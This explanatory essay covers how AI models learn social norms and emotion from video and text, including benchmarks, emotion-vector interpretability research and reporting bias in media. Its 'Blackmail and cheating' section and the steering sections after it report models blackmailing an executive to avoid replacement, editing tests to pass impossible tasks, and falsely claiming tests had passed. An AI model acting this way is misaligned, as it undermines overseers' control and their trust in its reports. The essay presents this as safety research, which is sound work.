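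The language models' success is weaker evidence for the value of text than it seems, because a person had already watched each clip and picked out what mattered. Garcia and colleagues had also asked the caption writers to describe "actions and interactions", which pointed them towards the social content. Captions for clips with a lot of communication often included words such as "talking".

Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* noted that the researchers tested mainly openly available models, some of them several years old, and not the latest from the leading companies. Most of the 350 models were also image-only, which helps to explain why perception looked so much worse here than in EgoNormia. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current multimodal models can see, though it is good evidence that a network can become excellent at recognising objects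 without learning much about how people relate to each other.

### Learning from the brains of people watching *Friends*

If ordinary training on video misses social information, the reactions of human viewers might supply it. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) tried this with brain scans of six people who had watched the sitcom *Friends*. They started with a small model already trained on about 130,000 hours of video with sound, more than twice a ten-year-old's waking hours. They then trained a separate copy for each viewer on three seasons, adjusting its weights to better predict that viewer's brain activity from about 12 seconds of an episode. The activity was in the superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people process social interactions.

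These copies became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even after the researchers removed all clips from *Friends*. They outperformed both the original model and a control copy trained on the same episodes without the brain data, so the improvement came from the viewers' reactions.

However, the copies were no better overall at recognising emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. The model may have learned something about sitcoms rather than about people in general. The study used one small model and six viewers, so it can only show that the method is possible. A system with only the internet, a camera and a microphone would not have brain scans, but it could look for weaker signs of an audience's reaction, such as laughter.

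### Where the newest models stand

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) compared how well AI models understand social norms in text and in pictures. It used 30 short stories about five norms, such as knocking before entering and offering a seat to an elderly person, and turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each version, such as whether anyone had broken the norm and whether anyone had scolded them. On average, the models answered 95.3% of the questions correctly from text and 83.6% from pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% from text and 92.5% from pictures.

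The drawings, which GPT-4o produced, could explain some of this gap. But outside readers who checked two of the norms agreed with the researchers on about 96% of the picture questions, so people found the drawings only slightly harder than the text. The comparison was published in March 2026, when GPT-4o and the other four models were already old.

PsycheMME, from October 2026, includes much newer ones. Hu and colleagues scored the models' reasons as well as their answers:

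credit = a × c × e × l ÷ 1.44

Here a is the correctness of the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the model gave an informative explanation and 0 if it did not. The term e is how well the cues in the episode support the explanation, and l is how logical the explanation is, each from 0 to 1.2. A correct answer earns full credit if its explanation has strong support and fully coherent logic, and about 69% if both are merely acceptable, at 1.0 each. Only the first column of scores in the table ignores the explanations.

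| Model | Correct answers, all skills | Credit, all skills | Credit for noticing cues | Credit for inferring needs | Credit for timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85.7% | 80.0% | 91.8% | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.3% | 76.7% | 89.3% | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.1% | 76.0% | 92.1% | 67.3% | 33.0% |

All 17 models were weakest at timing, which means deciding whether and when to respond, wait, listen or leave someone alone. Even when they chose the right answer about timing, the judge rated the evidence for it as weak or contradicted in half the cases, compared with 8% for other single-choice questions. The judge was a language model, so these ratings are not exact, but the difference is large.

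Combining several models' answers did not help with timing either. For 92% of the timing questions, at least one of the eight proprietary models was right. The best single model got 67%, but a vote among all eight got only 58%, because the models often chose the same wrong answer. Language models also made the same mistakes as one another when they predicted norms from text.

#### Guessing too early

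AIRIS suggests why timing is so hard. Its 8,000 questions are about 357 first-person clips, and for most of them a model is given the clip only up to the moment of the question, which is all a robot in the room would have seen. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall score, 0.726 out of 1, and scored 0.936 on noticing cues such as gaze and gestures.

Some questions are asked before anyone could know what the other person wants, so the right answer is that there is not enough evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named a specific intention in 42% of these cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 57%. A customer who reaches towards a shelf may want to buy something or may only be steadying herself, and an assistant that rushes over before this is clear would be a nuisance.

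Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model got its whole reaction right, meaning whether to get involved, what kind of action to take, which specific action and, where relevant, what kind of thing to say. No model scored above 14.7%. Three small models scored 14.4% with exactly the pattern of results that a model would produce by never stepping in, so a model that never stepped in would apparently score about as well as the best one.

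More reasoning before answering left one Qwen model's score practically unchanged and lowered another's by 6.4 points. It lowered scores most consistently on questions that rewarded restraint. Zhou and colleagues think models use words to fill gaps in what they have seen, and abandon correct first answers as they reason.

The models seemed better at judging an exchange after it had ended. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.903 on whether people had followed norms of distance, physical behaviour and communication. But most of the exchanges contained no violation, so a model could score well by labelling nearly all of them acceptable. On a separate measure of detecting violations, no model in the main results scored above 0.589.

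### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

Most of the questions above make it clear that they concern social behaviour, but a robot sent to fetch a parcel gets no such hint. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. A multimodal model received a first-person picture and an ordinary goal, and planned a series of actions. In one example, the goal was to go to a rubbish bin across the road, and the picture showed a pedestrian crossing that the instruction did not mention. In every scene, the model could reach the goal whether or not it followed the norm.

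The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored the models' actions rather than their statements. Overall, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm.

When Zhao and colleagues repeated the scenes with a broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, compliance rose from 24.7% to 43.9%. Stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. For example, models looking for a friend's ball almost always entered someone's private bedroom without asking. Stating the rule raised compliance in that scene from 0.7% to 71.3% of trials.

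These models almost certainly knew that guests should not wander into bedrooms, since language models predict much subtler norms from text. But they had to connect this knowledge with an open door in a picture while they were busy looking for a ball. A further experiment with Gemini 3 Pro separated the two steps by varying the help it received:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
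|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from a small model that saw the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The database did not help the model, but the description did. A sentence saying that a tap was running, or that people were standing in a line, worked nearly as well as stating the rule. If the model had simply lacked the norms, the database should have helped and the description should not have. The model apparently had the norm and could see the tap, but did not treat the tap as important until the description mentioned it.

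However, the contrast is probably somewhat overstated. A few of the descriptions nearly stated the rule, such as one that told the model to consider whether it should enter the bedroom even though the door was open. The researchers also did not check whether the norms from the database were relevant to each scene, so the condition that used them may have failed because the search returned irrelevant ones.

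Models also have difficulty balancing a norm they have noticed against their goal. In one task, a lost visitor must ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the models both followed the rule and asked for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, because they more often avoided interrupting by asking nobody. Across all tasks, as the help became more specific, failures to recognise the norm became rarer, but failures to balance it against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9% of trials.

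Without help, no model ever washed a plate after eating or put a mop back after cleaning. Some of the scoring was strict, because a trial ended when the model judged its task complete, and a person who left a plate on the table for ten minutes might still wash it later. The scenes were also simple simulations, and the norms do not hold everywhere.

Newer models have the same problem, at least in *NormGym*, a test from November 2026. Claude Opus 5 completed over 95% of the tasks, but did so while following the norm in at most 55.3% of cases. The figure was at most 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 88% for people. A language model that was given the norms in advance reached about 90%.

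Training can help a model notice the details that matter in a scene. The hints in the table came from NormPredictor, a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on pictures paired with descriptions of the relevant details and the norm that followed from them. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes, and its hints more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance. Compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7% when the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor, so the hints depended on the picture. But people had screened the descriptions used in training, and ordinary film has no such descriptions. A film may show a guest stopping at a bedroom door to knock without identifying the door as the relevant detail.

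## Learning to read and show emotion

Emotions are harder than manners to learn from recordings, because recordings seldom reveal what people felt behind their expressions. Multimodal models are fairly good at explaining why somebody in a film is upset, but they often mistake a polite smile for happiness. Language models also have internal representations of emotion, which affect how the models behave.

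### Training on an observer's guess

To build an emotion recognition system, researchers usually collect pictures of faces, recordings of voices or clips from films, and ask annotators to label each one with an emotion. Training then works much like pretraining, except that the model predicts the annotator's label instead of the next word. A dataset may have very few annotators. *Watching Movies Like a Human* (Ze, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists one for AFEW, a film dataset with 30,000 labelled items, and three for MELD, a dataset of conversations.

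Such labels are unreliable training targets because the observer can be wrong. If a waiter hides his anger at a rude diner behind a smile, the annotator may label him "happy", and training will penalise a model that correctly answers "angry". With enough labels like this, the model learns to recognise how people appear to feel, even when they feel something else.

Acting makes the problem worse, since an actor may express an emotion differently from someone who feels it. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* notes that most research on emotion in the voice has used acted expressions. It also finds little and conflicting evidence that people spontaneously make the expressions predicted by the best-known theory of emotion.

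### Do faces reveal emotions?

That theory is basic emotion theory, which *The relational ground of emotion* summarises as the claim that all humans are born with six emotions (happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise) and express them with the same faces in every culture. If this were true, an AI could identify these emotions from a camera image of the face alone.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements do not map reliably onto emotions. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry, and seldom scowl otherwise. Researchers call these two properties reliability and specificity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 30% of his angry moments, and also scowls during 5% of his other moments, perhaps when he is concentrating. The probability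 that he is angry when he scowls is then:

(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24

A scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 24%, but a system that labelled every scowling person "angry" would still be wrong about three times out of four.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tested reliability and specificity on photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. The actors' faces varied a lot when they portrayed the same emotion. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise showed even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers' inferences from a photograph also depended on whether they saw the scenario with it.

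Culture also complicates learning to read emotion. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *The relational ground of emotion* cites a study in which Trobriand Islanders saw threat or aggression in a face that researchers had coded as fearful.

There is also substantial evidence for a link between faces and feelings. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, people reported their emotions as they watched amusing or sad films. Observers' ratings of the viewers' faces were associated with those reports. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

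*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it studied. The 21 include four of the five expressions that earlier research had found in consistent contexts in ancient American sculpture. Watching the same films could lead people today to agree, but it cannot explain the overlap with ancient sculpture.

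The two sides disagree less than it first seems. The newer defence has replaced six fixed expressions with many dimensions that blend into one another, and its results are patterns across thousands of people. A pattern can be real across 45,231 videos and still be too weak to show what one person is feeling. The sceptics are therefore right about the point that matters most in practice for a system with a camera, which is that it should not assume that a face reliably shows what someone feels.

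An AI could use more than the face, though. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* for studying how people express genuine emotions with the whole body, in motion and in context. This favours video over photographs, and models that understand the situation rather than only classify faces.

### How well current models read emotion

General multimodal models can take the situation into account. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE-Bench, which tests how well they do this with 3,746 questions about 646 clips. In one clip, a customer in a shoe shop tells an employee that he is going to steal the shoes, and the employee politely offers him a different size. A system that looked only at the employee's manner would conclude that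 nothing was wrong.

The questions cover five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100:

| Task | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the feeling and how it shows | 83.6 | 56.6 | 54.3 |
| Tell whether and how the person is disguising it | 72.3 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Explain its cause | 85.6 | 77.1 | 70.7 |
| Predict its effect on someone | 78.9 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Reconstruct the whole episode | 75.4 | 60.8 | 56.1 |

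Two people answered 50 questions per task, while the models answered every question. On the same 250 questions, people averaged 79 and GPT-5 averaged 59. Models built specifically for emotion did far worse than the general ones, averaging 21 at best, although the scoring program could not read the format of many of their answers.

The models came closest to people at identifying what caused an emotion. The researchers tested two models with different inputs, and both got more help from the subtitles than from the pictures on this task, so knowledge learned from text probably contributes a lot. The models were weakest on disguised emotions, and made opposite mistakes depending on the question. When Li and colleagues asked how a person was managing their emotional display, and the display matched the feeling, GPT-5 and two other systems claimed that the person was disguising something 76% to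 96% of the time. When the researchers only asked for a description of the clip, GPT-5 identified the real feeling in just half of the moments where it differed from the display. Similarly, models often knew social norms but did not apply them until something drew attention to them.

Analysing the situation from each character's point of view helps. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 notes on what the events meant for each character's goals and standards, it identified the real feeling in 60% of those moments, compared with 50% without the notes.

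The gap between people and models is probably smaller now, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025. GPT-5 also received only eight still frames and the subtitles, without sound, though doubling the number of frames made little difference. The problem with labels also affects this benchmark to some extent. Many of its clips come from films, so a character's "real feeling" is what annotators inferred from the story, after correcting a model's draft.

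### Predicting what the viewer feels

Films can also teach a system about the audience's emotions, which often differ from the characters'. When a woman hums cheerfully in her kitchen, unaware of the intruder behind her, the audience is tense. Ze and colleagues built a dataset for predicting viewers' emotions, with the aim of helping a robot watch films with people.

The researchers played 224 film trailers on a screen and recorded them with a camera at the height of a robot's head, from several angles and in different light. They took one frame per second, 28,667 in all, and five annotators reported which of ten emotions each frame made them feel. The annotators gave each emotion a confidence score from 0 to 5, and the emotion with the highest total became the frame's label. If three annotators gave "neutral" a 1 and two gave "tense" a 4, the label was "tense", by 8 points to 3.

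These labels are better than an observer's guess in one respect, because the annotators reported their own reactions. But five people labelling frames one after another may not react like a cinema audience.

The model, a version of Qwen that the researchers trained further, labelled 57.7% of frames correctly when it saw one frame alone, and 63.0% when it had several frames, sound and a summary of the story so far. These figures overstate the model's skill, because always answering "neutral" would be right for more than 40% of the frames. Macro-F1 is a stricter measure that gives each emotion equal weight, however rare it is. The model's macro-F1 score rose from 19.0 to 26.0 out of 100 with the extra context, so it still missed most of the less common emotions.

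Models trained on the original trailers scored 28.0 on macro-F1 on similar footage, but only 16.7 on the same kind of material filmed off a screen. A system that learned emotion from clean digital films might therefore do much worse on footage from its own camera.

Ze and colleagues' model predicts how five people rated a frame, although the paper describes its output as the robot's own emotional response. A robot could use this prediction to gasp at the right moment, whether or not anything had startled it.

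### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found something more general than the reproduction of sympathetic phrases that usually follow bad news.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experienced that emotion, which makes 205,200 stories in all. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For each story, the researchers averaged these lists from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then calculated:

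emotion vector = average activation for that emotion's stories − average activation across all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short and about people. If one number in the list averages 5.0 across all emotions and 5.2 in the stories about fear, the "afraid" vector has 0.2 in that position. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these presumably had nothing to do with emotion.

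Researchers test whether an emotion vector is active on a new text by measuring how far the model's activations point in the vector's direction. Sofroniew and colleagues measured this on a large collection of other documents and found that the vectors were most active on passages about the matching emotion. The vectors were also active on text that described a situation without naming an emotion. A message about a daughter's first steps activated "happy", and one about an eviction notice activated "desperate".

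A further check showed that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one message, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than at 1,000. The model was evidently representing a danger that the user had not noticed.

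The vectors' arrangement also resembles the one psychologists have found in people's ratings of emotions. The vectors varied most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which correlated at .81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The direction with the next most variation correlated at .66 with ratings of arousal, which separate intense emotions such as outrage from quiet ones such as nostalgia. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, because even simple representations of words have a similar structure.

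### Changing what the model prefers

To test whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour, the researchers added one to its activations while it was running, a technique called steering.

The researchers first listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair, in both orders. They used the 4,032 choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

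The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, the chance of winning against a rival depends on the difference in scores, d:

probability of being chosen = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

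An activity level with its rival would therefore win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the steering effect correlated at .85 with how closely each vector had tracked the model's preferences beforehand. The vectors therefore cause some of the variation in preferences. But these were answers to questions about preferences, and a model may act differently when it has a task to complete.

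### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes two tests that are closer to real behaviour. In one, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, although the released version rarely does. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while steering it towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

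Other emotions had more complicated effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost its hesitation.

The other test gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete without cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the task, and fell once the shortcut worked. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

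When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's writing became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. But when they increased "desperate", the model sometimes cheated just as much while its reasoning read as composed and methodical. An observer looking for signs of emotion in the text would have missed the effect of "desperate". A model's writing therefore does not always show what is driving its behaviour, and the same is true of people.

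### Why text would produce such representations

Anthropic attributes the vectors to how models are trained. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, and a guilty character makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Representing emotions therefore helps a model predict text, as encoding norms does, and it helps more if the model connects each emotion with its causes and the actions that follow. One general representation of desperation helps it predict text about debtors, cornered thieves and students before an exam.

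Developers cannot specify in post-training how the assistant should react in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people, including how desperate people behave. Post-training does change how active the emotion vectors are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

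If this explanation is right, a model without any post-training should have similar vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained. The main direction again separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlated at .72 with human ratings. The correlation for arousal reached .67, but only with all 171 emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. Much of the structure was already present in the fixed lists of numbers that represent individual tokens before the model processes any context. Claude wrote the stories for this study too, so Gemma's vectors reflect emotion as Claude portrays it.

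The choice of stories matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from two small models, using two sets of stories for each. They recovered the pleasantness direction every time, with peak correlations between .72 and .83. The correlations for arousal reached .45 with stories written by one of the models and .21 with stories written by the other.

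### Steering other models

Neither of these replications used steering, so they show that other models represent emotions similarly, but not that these representations affect the models' behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* did use steering, and found that emotion vectors changed the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion weights.

The evidence on blackmail is weaker. *Gemotions*, a project that repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, reports blackmail rates of 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added, 91% with calm subtracted and 82% with calm added. These differences go in the expected direction, but each figure comes from only 100 trials. The largest gap, 9 points, is less than twice its standard error of about 4.8 points, so it could be due to chance.

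The results for cheating are much stronger. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) suspected that a general sense that the task is going badly pushes a model to cheat, and that desperation is only part of that sense. They had models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. They told the models not to use emotional words, and none of the stories involved cheating. Their "going badly" vector was the difference in average activation between the two kinds of story.

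They then gave Qwen3.6-27B an impossible programming task, on which it normally cheated by editing tests that it had instructions to leave alone. Subtracting different vectors, all at the same strength, had very different effects:

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Going badly | 39% |
| Emotional part of "going badly" | 33% |

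The emotional part is a blend of unpleasant emotions, most similar to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated". It worked much better than desperation alone, which suggests that single emotion words describe the model's internal states only roughly. At this strength, the model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest solutions for longer.

Doubling the strength ended the cheating, but for a worrying reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly wrote that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. Training a model never to be distressed might likewise produce one that doesn't detect its own failures.

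The effect varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating on another task from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating from 42% to 20% on one task but had no effect on another, where the model did not seem to treat copying a competitor's work as forbidden. The effective doses were also about ten times larger than the natural rise before Qwen cheats, so this state probably explains only part of the cheating without steering.

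### Does the model feel anything?

None of these experiments shows that it does, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that they do. They call what they found functional emotions. The vectors are also active when the model processes other people's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active first for the executive's pleading emails, and only later for the assistant's own situation. An active vector therefore shows that an emotion is relevant to the text, as fear is when a novelist writes about a frightened child. The researchers also did not find a lasting mood in the model's activations. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the current passage, although the model can look back at earlier ones.

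In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that even the term "functional emotion" is justified. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such changes in Claude, whose computation has the same fixed structure whichever vector is active. They also point out that brain activity during fear varies a lot between people and occasions, so they think a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means than like fear.

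This objection is strong against the early checks on text, which a model could pass with only a concept of fear. It is weaker against the steering results, because a vector that determines how soon a model gives up on honest work affects something like motivation over many steps. Goldenberg and Gross might reply that any other feature of the context could have the same effect. They do not require a body or conscious feeling, so evidence of lasting changes in how a model processes information could persuade them.

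Such evidence would still not settle whether the model feels emotions. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Representing emotions helps a model predict human writing whether or not it feels them, so we would expect to find the vectors in either case.

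## How speeches, entertainment and social media misrepresent people

A model can learn everything its recordings contain and still be wrong about people, because some kinds of behaviour are much more likely than others to end up in a recording. The resulting error is called selection bias. Its size depends on how often a behaviour really happens, f, and how likely somebody is to record it when it does, r:

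share of the record = (f × r) ÷ (sum of f × r over all behaviours)

Suppose that 2% of family dinners include a quarrel, and that a dinner with a quarrel is 50 times as likely to appear on screen as a peaceful one. The share of screen dinners with a quarrel is then:

(0.02 × 50) ÷ (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.51

A model that took these dinners as typical would expect quarrels about 25 times too often. More footage would not correct this, because ten million dinners chosen this way would contain the same share of quarrels as ten thousand. The bias disappears only if r is the same for every behaviour, since r then cancels out of the formula. An always-on camera comes close to this within one room, as long as people forget it is there. In speeches, drama and social media, r varies greatly, and a learner usually cannot look it up.

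### What writers leave out

Researchers can estimate r where an independent count of the behaviour exists. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), did this for traffic accidents. They compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times that phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occurred in about a trillion words of web text from around the same time. The last column below divides the mentions by the crashes:

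| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

About one in 53,500 of these crashes was an aeroplane crash, but aeroplane crashes got 23% of the mentions. The comparison is rough because the text covers many years and countries. Thousands of pages may also discuss the same disaster, although a language model trains on all of them.

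Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between life and text reporting bias. In the same text, "murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They attribute the bias partly to people leaving out the obvious, which Riedl also noted, and partly to people preferring to talk about what interests others. Such bias once led Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, to conclude that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it contained from that period were.

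Reporting bias is a particular problem for learning social norms, because following a norm often means not doing something. Hardly anyone writes that nobody shouted in the library today. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in image captions. It estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge web collection, stated that something was visibly not the case. Models trained on such captions were poor at negation, counting, positions and the order of events. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not fix this.

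Asking people for the missing information helped. Annotators told to describe pictures in more detail mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often, and models trained on such descriptions improved. These tests concerned objects, and many of the models were old, so the results are only indirect evidence about manners. Still, they suggest that developers who want a model to learn what polite people avoid doing may have to pay someone to write it down.

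### Political speeches

Politicians speak to win support, so what they say and how they say it depend on who is listening. The clearest evidence comes from C-SPAN, the American channel that began televising debates in the House of Representatives in 1979 and in the Senate in 1986. *Televised Debates and Emotional Appeals in Politics* compared how speeches changed in the two chambers, using the Senate to estimate what would have happened in the House without cameras. Emotional appeals increased in the House relative to the Senate, which suggests that the cameras caused the increase.

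Members of the British House of Commons use more emotive language in Prime Minister's Questions, which airs live, than in less prominent debates. The difference holds even when the same members speak on the same topics.

The style of American speeches has also changed over time. *Emotion and Reason in Political Language* (Gennaro and Ash, 2022) measured emotionality in six million congressional speeches from 1858 to 2014. It rose sharply in wartime and has increased since the late 1970s. *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches* (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues, 2024) scored speeches by their similarity to 49 words such as "fact" and "proof", minus their similarity to 35 words such as "guess" and "believe". The score peaked in 1975–76 and then fell to its lowest level in 145 years of records. *The Rise of Anger* (2026) reports that anger in congressional speeches is at its highest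 level in a century and a half.

A model trained on these speeches might therefore portray Americans in general as having become angrier and less interested in evidence since the 1970s. Even if that is true, the speeches are poor evidence for it, because the cameras arrived at about the time the trend began and party leaders influence who gets to speak.

The speeches would also mislead a learner about sincerity. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, 2026) found that members of Congress used less evidence-based language on Twitter than in the chamber. Members who used more of it in one place also tended to use more in the other, with a correlation of .44, so each had a personal style that the setting altered. A system that took every angry post as a sign of how its author felt would ignore the effect of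 the setting. Assuming that the anger was fake would be equally wrong, since a politician may be truly angry and show it only when it helps. These studies measure words, and words alone cannot show whether the anger is sincere.

The most harmful lesson would probably be about disagreement. Speakers in a televised debate are often trying to persuade people watching at home, so they have little reason to concede a point to their opponent. Friends who disagree about where to eat have to reach a decision and stay friends. Politicians also compromise, but much of this happens in private and leaves no transcript to learn from. The 2026 study found that members with more extreme voting records used less evidence-based language, and that members who used more of it were slightly better at getting bills passed. The correlation was only .14, but it suggests that the most heated speeches are not a good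 guide to how politicians reach agreement, let alone how families do.

An AI can still learn from speeches how people address a crowd, which values speakers expect their audience to share, and what language suits a memorial or a declaration of war, but speeches are a poor model for conversation.

### Film and television

Scriptwriters need conflict, and a story in which everyone behaves considerately is hard to sell. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* summarises researchers' counts of events and characters on American prime-time television. Crime was at least ten times as common as in real life. There were five or six acts of physical violence an hour, and well over half of all major characters were involved in violence. Men outnumbered women by three to one. These figures are decades old, and current programmes may differ.

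The programmes also misrepresented who commits violence and who suffers it. White men were more likely to be shown committing it, while women, minorities, the old and the young were more likely to be shown as victims. A model trained on this material could learn false ideas about who is dangerous and who is weak, even if it corrected for the total amount of violence.

Researchers have spent decades studying whether television distorts its viewers' beliefs. George Gerbner and colleagues, who called their approach cultivation analysis, described television as a centralised system of storytelling that contributes to people's picture of social reality. They ask questions whose answers differ between television and real life, then compare the responses of heavy viewers with those of otherwise similar light viewers. According to A First Look, a website on communication theory, heavy viewers believed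 that 5% of people work in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, which Gerbner called the "mean world syndrome".

Critics have disputed this evidence for decades. Fear could cause the viewing, since people who are afraid to go out at night have more time for television. Survey results are also mixed on whether the total amount of viewing matters more than particular programmes, such as the news. The effect is also small. Across 406 samples of viewers since the 1970s, the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs is about .11, so differences in viewing account for only about 1% of the differences in belief.

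The effect on a model could be larger. People can compare television with their own street, where they have probably never seen a shooting, but a model trained only on recordings has no experience of its own to compare them with. On the other hand, its training data usually include crime statistics and census tables, which few television viewers read. The human studies show that a distorted record can distort beliefs, but they give little idea of how much it would distort a model's.

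### Social media

Social media might seem a better sample, because ordinary people write it, often about their own lives. But a few of them write much more than the rest. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline, as if reflected in a distorting mirror. Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a set of study notes on the paper, gives the figures that 3% of active accounts are toxic and that these produce 33% of all content. If so, the formula implies that a toxic account produces about 16 times as much as any other:

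(0.03 × 16) ÷ (0.03 × 16 + 0.97 × 1) ≈ 0.33

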